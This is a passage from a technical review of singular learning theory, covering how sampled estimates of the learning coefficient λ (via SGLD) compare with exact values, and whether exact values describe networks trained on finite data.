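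The pull towards the starting point lowers the estimate further. For K = w⁴⁰, integration by parts shows that even a perfect sampler returns

λ(1 − γ × average of w²).

With γ = 1 this is about 21% below λ, compared with about 1% for K = w⁴.

Larger steps would bring the chain to the wall sooner, but they risk making it diverge. If a chain with η = 10⁻⁵ lands at w = 1.1, the gradient there moves it to about −7 in the next step, and the numbers overflow soon afterwards.

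So the fixed setting can explain why the estimates are low and why the error tends to grow with depth. Better settings for each network would probably reduce the errors, but Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues did not test this. The problem would also be hard to notice without the exact values. The loss is already flat in a chain that has not yet reached the wall, so checking that the loss has stopped rising would not reveal the problem.

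### Flat directions in simpler models

Slow or hidden directions also affect models with much simpler losses. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* tests linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a hidden layer of width r. The exact coefficient is 100r − 0.5r². A curve fitted to the estimates has the terms 87.3r − 0.429r² and is about 12% too low over most of the range. Estimates can therefore follow a clean trend with the right shape and still be inaccurate.

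The same paper fits 500 data points with polynomials of degree up to about 1,000. These models are regular, so λ is half the number of coefficients, but the estimates were lower. The paper's explanation, that different polynomials can compute the same function on a restricted range of inputs, cannot be right because two different polynomials agree at only finitely many points.

A likelier cause is that many coefficients barely affect the loss. For inputs between −1/2 and 1/2, x²⁰ is always less than a millionth, so changing its coefficient by 1 changes the output by less than that. The pull towards the starting point completely hides such a small effect. At the highest degrees, there are also more coefficients than data points.

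### What convergence theory covers

SGLD approximates a continuous random motion called Langevin diffusion, and the difficulty for convergence proofs comes from replacing that motion with finite steps.

Hitchcock and Hoogland explain that proofs that SGLD converges over the whole parameter space require the gradient to grow at most linearly with distance, or impose a similar limit. The loss of a linear network with N layers is a polynomial of degree 2N, so its gradient has degree 2N − 1. Only a single-layer network meets the condition, and it is a regular model. They also cite a 2011 theorem by Hutzenthaler, Jentzen and Kloeden which implies that the full-gradient version of the sampler diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

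This is consistent with the good results on deep linear networks. The smallest two-layer network has loss K = w₁²w₂². If both weights equal u, a gradient step multiplies them by 1 − ηnβu². With η = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and nβ = 72,000, the step leaves them farther from zero only if u is greater than about 37. At twice that value, one step multiplies the weights by −7 and the next by about −390. A chain that starts near zero, with a pull of strength 1, will practically never get that far in 50,000 steps. With η = 10⁻⁵, however, the limit drops to about 1.7, which the chain can easily reach.

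Even a proof of global convergence would not be enough to justify the local estimates, because a chain that explored the whole target distribution could leave the chosen minimum for a more degenerate one, as in the squaring network example. Watanabe's theorem on estimating λ does not cover the experiments either, because it assumes a bounded parameter set and the Gaussian pull does not confine the chain to one. Hitchcock and Hoogland describe the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

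### Networks with no known value

Some ways of checking the estimates don't require knowing the exact coefficient. Lau and colleagues compared SGLD with the Metropolis-adjusted Langevin algorithm (MALA), which uses the whole dataset at each step and rejects some steps to correct the error caused by their finite size. On a small ReLU network, the two samplers gave matching estimates for datasets of 100 to 100,000 points. This suggests that SGLD's use of minibatches does little to distort the estimates for that network. But both samplers started at the same point and used the same step size, so if the chains were too short to converge, both estimates could be wrong and still match.

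Another test multiplied one layer of a ReLU network by a constant and adjusted the next layer to compensate, which leaves the learning coefficient λ unchanged. The estimate stayed the same as the constant varied over eight orders of magnitude, but the relative step sizes of the layers had to be set by hand to match the rescaling.

Their largest study without exact values trained ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled photographs. They varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time and repeated each run with five random seeds. Runs with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum had lower estimates and higher test accuracy. They kept the sampler settings fixed within each set of runs and removed the few chains that diverged or gave negative estimates.

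The results show that the training method consistently changes the loss surface around the trained weights, but not that it changes λ. With 50,000 images and 3,000 sampling steps at η = 2 × 10⁻⁷, and ignoring minibatch noise, a direction with curvature 1 adds about 0.46 to the estimate and a direction with curvature 0.1 adds only about 0.12, though both should add 1/2. So if a higher learning rate leads to less sharply curved minima, the estimate falls even when λ stays the same.

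Absolute values are even harder to interpret. Lau and colleagues obtained estimates of about 1,000 for a ReLU network with 1.9 million weights, trained to recognize handwritten digits. With their settings of γ = 100 and nβ of about 5,500, the pull outweighs the loss in every direction with curvature below about 0.02, so those directions add less than half of what they should. The estimates therefore do not show how far λ lies below d/2, which is about 930,000.

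Lau and colleagues also trained a language model with 3.3 million parameters ten times and got similar estimates each time. This shows that the method is repeatable, but comparing the runs would not reveal an error common to all ten.

Hitchcock and Hoogland tracked individual attention heads in a four-layer language model during training. The RMSProp version of SGLD gave consistent curves, while plain SGLD did not. When the step size was too large, the RMSProp version returned an error, but plain SGLD could return a plausible number with no sign of a problem.

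### Correcting for noise

Cai tested the variance method on the losses u² and u²v², which both have λ = 1/2, after adding artificial noise to every loss value. The method returned 6.8 and 6.7 without the noise correction, and 0.58 and 0.43 with it. The 0.43 for u²v² is close to the 0.42 that perfect sampling would give at this temperature, which is below 1/2 because u²v² has multiplicity 2. Estimating λ from the average loss, with the lowest noisy value as the baseline, gave about 11 for both losses.

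Cai then followed five networks as they learned to recognize handwritten digits. The exact coefficients of these networks are unknown, and the table shows that the choice of method affected even whether the estimate rose or fell between two stages of training.

| Method | Epoch 40 | Epoch 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss above its value at the trained weights | 253 | 373 |
| Average loss above the lowest value on the chain | 117 | 91 |
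| Variance of the loss, uncorrected | 801 | 559 |
| Variance of the loss, corrected for minibatch noise | 180 | 228 |

The uncorrected variance fell because the minibatch noise fell. The corrected variance rose in all five networks, and in 19 of 20 cases when Cai repeated the test with four strengths of pull. But the rise disappeared after a further adjustment removed a linear component. Cai therefore treats the corrected variance as a diagnostic that depends on the strength of the pull, not as λ.

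### Settings that do not carry over

Lau and colleagues found that the same setting produced very different acceptance probabilities even within one size class of linear networks, because the shape of the loss varies between networks and between points of the same network. They suggest that existing methods for transferring training settings from small networks to large ones might help.

*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) lists having to tune each model as a drawback of sampling and proposes a method that doesn't sample. The method finds a direction in which the network has stopped using its weights, moves a distance t along it, and measures how fast the Fisher information grows. It then infers that K rises like t^(2k) and assigns the direction the coefficient 1/(2k). In trained linear networks with three, four and five layers, where k should equal the number of layers, the measured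 values of k were 3.00, 4.02 and 5.07.

This gives one number for each direction, but λ also depends on how the directions combine. For K = w₁²w₂², setting w₁ = w₂ = t gives K = t⁴ and a coefficient of 1/4, but λ is 1/2.

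## Would an exact value describe a network trained on finite data?

An exact value may not describe such a network, because λ is defined in the limit as the tolerance ε approaches zero, while with n data points the relevant tolerance is about 1/n. Suppose that K = w₁² + 10⁻¹²w₂², with both parameters between −1 and 1. This model is regular and λ = 1. But with a million data points, the second term is far too small to matter, so the volume of parameters with K < ε shrinks like √ε and the model behaves as if λ were 1/2. The second term starts to matter only when n approaches 10¹².

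The effective exponent is the slope of log V(ε) against log ε at a finite tolerance ε, and λ is the limit of that slope as ε goes to zero. A perfect sampler at inverse temperature β measures roughly the effective exponent at ε = 1/(nβ).

### Learning zero, mode by mode

Dmitry Vaintrob, in the online essay *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* (SLT is singular learning theory), argues that even a small network whose λ is known cannot reach the limit. The network has one input, 128 tanh units, one output and no biases, so it has 256 weights. The true function is zero and the inputs follow a standard normal distribution.

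Vaintrob writes the network's output as a sum of Hermite polynomials: x, x³ − 3x and so on, each scaled so that its average square is 1. The product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero over normally distributed inputs, so the loss splits into separate contributions,

K(w) = (c₁² + c₃² + c₅² + …)/2,

where c_k is the amount of the k-th polynomial, or mode, in the output. Even modes are missing because tanh is odd.

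The coefficients shrink quickly with k, at a rate that depends on how far tanh extends into the complex plane before it becomes infinite at ±iπ/2. For input weights up to 1, c_k² shrinks roughly like exp(−π√k).

A sample of n points cannot detect a mode whose c_k² is far below 1/n. Only modes with k up to about (log n/π)² matter, and half of those are even. Each detectable mode adds at most 1/2 to the estimated coefficient, so, leaving out constant factors,

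λ̂ ≤ (log n)²/(4π²).

For a million data points, the right-hand side is about 5. Vaintrob conjectures that the estimate grows in proportion to (log n)² until it reaches λ. If so, the free energy would grow like (log n)³ at first and like log n afterwards. Estimates from a sampling experiment followed the quadratic curve, but Vaintrob warns that sampling at such low temperatures is unreliable.

Counting modes in this way has a sound basis. Watanabe (2026), in *A Statistical Difference between Single-Layer Learning and Hierarchical Learning*, gives the output weights a Gaussian prior and integrates over them exactly. For fixed input weights, the result depends on the eigenvalues ν of a matrix that holds the average product of every pair of hidden units' outputs. Each eigenvalue contributes

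½ × nν/(nν + 1)

to the effective exponent. This is close to 1/2 if ν is well above 1/n and close to zero if it is well below.

Vaintrob took the exact λ to be 64. An estimate of 64 requires 128 detectable modes, and the 128th odd mode, k = 255, becomes detectable only when n reaches about exp(π√255), or 6 × 10²¹. Vaintrob concludes that the exact coefficient applies only to astronomically large datasets, and that the required size grows roughly exponentially with the size of the model.

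### The correction

The value 64 is wrong because it is half the codimension of W₀, which is only an upper bound on λ for a nonlinear network. Vaintrob had judged that the extra degeneracy where the sheets of W₀ meet was too weak to lower λ below this bound. The formula for one-input tanh networks gives λ = 260/46, or about 5.7. Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, pointed out the discrepancy in a comment, and Watanabe sent Vaintrob the same correction by email.

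An estimate of 5.7 needs only 11 or 12 detectable modes. The twelfth odd mode has k = 23, and exp(π√23) is about 3.5 million. The required dataset is therefore more than 10¹⁵ times smaller, and people routinely use datasets of this size.

This figure could be too high or too low. All 128 units contribute to each mode, which makes the modes easier to detect and lowers the figure. But units with similar input weights have nearly the same output, so the network cannot adjust the modes independently, which raises the figure. The count is also only an upper bound on the estimate. It no longer rules out that a few million data points are enough, but it doesn't show that they are.

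Vaintrob accepted the correction but replied that the problem remains, because the free energy stays well below the asymptotic prediction until n is very large. The mode count supports this for wider networks. Since λ is about √H/2 for H hidden units, the count gives n ≈ exp(4.4 H^(1/4)), again ignoring constant factors. With 10,000 units, λ is 50 and n is about 2 × 10¹⁹. The amount of data required still grows faster than any power of the width, though far more slowly than with λ = H/2.

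Gerraty objected that this relies on λ growing with the width, and that λ does not do so in wide linear networks, even if a softmax follows the output. In that case, the amount of data required to reach the limit may not grow with the width either. Vaintrob agreed that linear networks have much lower coefficients.

### Bounded inputs

Changing the input distribution restores much of the original argument. Suppose the inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, and the prior is uniform between −1 and 1 for the input weights and standard normal for the output weights. The three largest eigenvalues of Watanabe's matrix are then typically about 12, 0.003 and 6 × 10⁻⁷. With a million data points, they contribute 0.50, 0.50 and 0.19 to the effective exponent, and the rest contribute almost nothing. The total is about 1.2, far below the exact value of 5.7.

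Each eigenvalue is several thousand times smaller than the one before. At that rate the eleventh is around 10⁻³⁵, so reaching the limit would require roughly 10³⁵ data points. A prior that allows larger input weights would make the eigenvalues fall more slowly.

The exact calculation supports the same conclusion. Most of the low-loss volume near the limit comes from input weights of size ε^(1/46), which the calculation assumes are small. These weights are still 0.74 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and fall to 0.1 only at ε = 10⁻⁴⁶.

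The difference matters for comparing models. With a million data points, the eigenvalues give a free energy penalty of about 12, while λ log n is about 78 and the BIC penalty is about 1,770. Using the exact coefficient is much more accurate than counting parameters, but it still overstates the penalty more than sixfold.

Watanabe reaches a different conclusion about the same kind of network, that singularities matter even when it is very wide. He compares training all the weights with training only the output weights while the input weights stay fixed at random values. The second model is regular, and its asymptotic prediction error is HN/(2n) for H hidden units and N outputs. Training all the weights gives a smaller error. With 128 hidden units and one output, the error is 5.7/n instead of 64/n. For 100 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and 100 outputs, he obtains at most about 13,737/n instead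 of 500,000/n.

Watanabe states these results for n much larger than H, but his eigenvalue formula shows that this condition isn't always enough. In the bounded-input example with a million data points, the network with fixed input weights has an error of about 1.2/n. The error would reach 64/n only with enough data to detect all 128 eigenvalues.

One-input networks are an extreme case, however, because they have only one mode of each degree. With 100 inputs, the cubic terms far outnumber the 10,000 hidden units, so the smallest eigenvalues need not be so small. Vaintrob expects the gap between the exact coefficient and finite-data behaviour to widen in more realistic settings, but the one-input calculation cannot establish that.

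### Singularities that are only approximate

The limit also depends on which features of the true function are exactly zero. A companion essay by Vaintrob, *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, considers a network that learns to write a matrix as a product of two smaller ones. The network's λ depends on the rank of the target matrix, the number of non-zero singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches different directions, and at finite n the data can detect only those above roughly 1/√n.

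If there is a large gap between the big singular values and the small ones, the detectable rank stays constant over a wide range of n, and the coefficient for that rank describes the network well. But Vaintrob notes that in trained networks, most of the singular values of a weight matrix follow a power law, with the i-th one proportional to i^(−α) and α between about 0.3 and 0.5. Since this leaves no such gap, the detectable rank keeps rising with n until every singular value is detectable, and no single coefficient applies over that range.

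The essay's other example is a network trained on modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. Mean field theory, a method from statistical physics, predicts the network's free energy, and experiments confirm the prediction. The leading term of the free energy is an integral over the distribution of the neurons' weights. According to Vaintrob, this integral need not be rational and does not come from the neighbourhood of any singularity.

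Even when each local coefficient is accurate, the relevant minimum can change with the number of data points, n. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* describes a trade-off in which the preferred minimum has the lowest value of nL + λ log n, so a small dataset can favour a minimum with a higher loss L and a lower coefficient λ. If one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another but a coefficient 50 lower, it is preferable up to about 670,000 data points. The global λ is the coefficient of the more accurate solution, so it does not describe a network trained on less data than that.

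### What the estimates measure instead

Vaintrob objects only to treating the sampled estimates as measurements of a singularity, not to the estimates themselves. On this view, they describe the size of the low-loss region at a particular tolerance, which controls Bayesian generalization at the corresponding sample size n.

Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, reach a related conclusion for language models. They decompose a distribution of text into modes, each of which links a pattern in the context to a pattern in the continuation. Under their assumptions, they prove that sampled estimates are insensitive to modes below a certain strength. An estimate therefore describes a simplified distribution with only the stronger patterns. Raising nβ brings in weaker ones, so they compare the inverse temperature to a resolution dial. Their result also helps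 explain why estimates can be reliable at weights that do not exactly minimize the population loss, since those weights may be close to a minimum for the simplified distribution.

If the estimates measure complexity at a finite tolerance, they should predict how much a network's weights can be changed before its loss rises substantially. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* tests this on the Pythia language models, with sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and checkpoints from 2,000 to 90,000 training steps. The experiment rounds every weight to one of a set of evenly spaced values and finds the smallest number of values that keeps the loss within 0.5 of its original level.

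Checkpoints with higher estimates needed more values. Over selected ranges of checkpoints, the relationship was nearly linear, with R² of at least 0.98 for every model shown. Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations gave a similar but weaker pattern, which levelled off late in training for the largest model. Noise proportional to each weight also did more damage to checkpoints with higher estimates, while noise of a fixed size gave mixed results.

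This is evidence that the estimates track a real property of networks whose λ is unknown. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the R² values, because the estimates rise steadily during training in most of these models. Anything else that rises steadily would also correlate with the number of values needed, and the paper's plots against the training step look similar.

The theory behind the experiment gets the direction right but not the size. It equates the volume of one rounding cell with V(ε), which gives

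bits per weight ≈ (λ/d) log₂(1/ε).

The estimates were in the hundreds. For the largest model, an estimate of 300 and a tolerance of 0.5 would give about 4 × 10⁻⁸ bits per weight, which is too few for any rounding scheme of this kind to work. One reason is that a cube with the same volume as a long, thin region does not fit inside it. If K = w₁² and w₂ is free, the low-loss region is a strip of width about √ε, and a square cell fits inside it only if the cell is that narrow in both directions.

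The tolerances also differ. At the experiment's nβ of 30, an estimate of 100 means the sampler's average loss is 3.3 above the trained value, well beyond the rounding threshold of 0.5. A correlation between complexity at one tolerance and robustness at another is useful, but it does not test the limit that defines λ.

Estimated coefficients can also help predict how changing the data will affect what networks learn. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained small transformers to classify bracket sequences, using data that can be classified perfectly either by checking that the brackets nest correctly or by just counting them. They measured how each training example affected the estimated coefficient of each solution, then reweighted the data to make one solution more complex. Retraining shifted the share of networks that learned each algorithm in the predicted direction. For this prediction,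 the finite-n estimates only need to change correctly when the data changes. The prediction also assumes that ordinary training favours the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior.

### Measuring the volume directly

Another approach estimates V(ε) directly instead of the exponent. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) start at the trained weights and move in random directions until the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the network's original predictions reaches a fixed threshold. They use these distances to estimate the volume, weighted by the distribution from which the initial weights were drawn. For Pythia's 31-million-parameter model and a threshold of 0.01, the estimated probability of drawing such a network at random is 1 in 10 to the power of 360 million.

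This probability corresponds to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits needed to send each weight as an ordinary 32-bit number. The estimated volume is probably much too small. Scherlis and Belrose explain that a few extremely long directions can supply most of the volume, and random directions almost always miss them. They reduce the error by sampling flatter directions more often, using information that the optimizer has already collected.

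Comparing networks was more informative. One image classifier with 3.4 million parameters was trained normally, and another was trained with an added incentive to do badly on a separate set of images. The second network generalized worse and ended with a smaller volume, although its volume was larger until about 30,000 training steps. Measuring volume at a finite tolerance can therefore distinguish networks without computing an exponent.

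When Scherlis and Belrose varied the threshold, the volume scaled with an exponent of about d/2, the value for a regular model. They suggest that the divergence from the trained network is less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian weighting cuts off the flat directions. The method could also produce this result. If K = w₁² and w₂ is free, the distance to the threshold along almost every direction is proportional to √ε, so a small sample of directions gives an area proportional to ε, while the true area within a bounded square is proportional to √ε. The exponent is therefore poor evidence that the network is regular.

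### Unavailable, or the wrong number?

How hard λ is to compute and whether it is relevant at finite n are separate questions. For deep linear networks, the exact value is available, and sampled estimates with a million data points come close to it, so that much data seems to be enough to approach the limit. For the tanh network with bounded inputs, the exact value is also available, but it applies only to datasets too large for anyone to collect. For a language model, the exact value is unavailable, and nobody knows how much data it would take to reach the limit.

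The right reference for checking a sampler is therefore the average excess loss at the same nβ. On the bounded-input tanh network, a perfect sampler with nβ equal to a million should return about 1.2, which would look 79% too low against the exact coefficient of 5.7. For this network, the average excess loss can be computed from Watanabe's eigenvalues without resolving any singularities.
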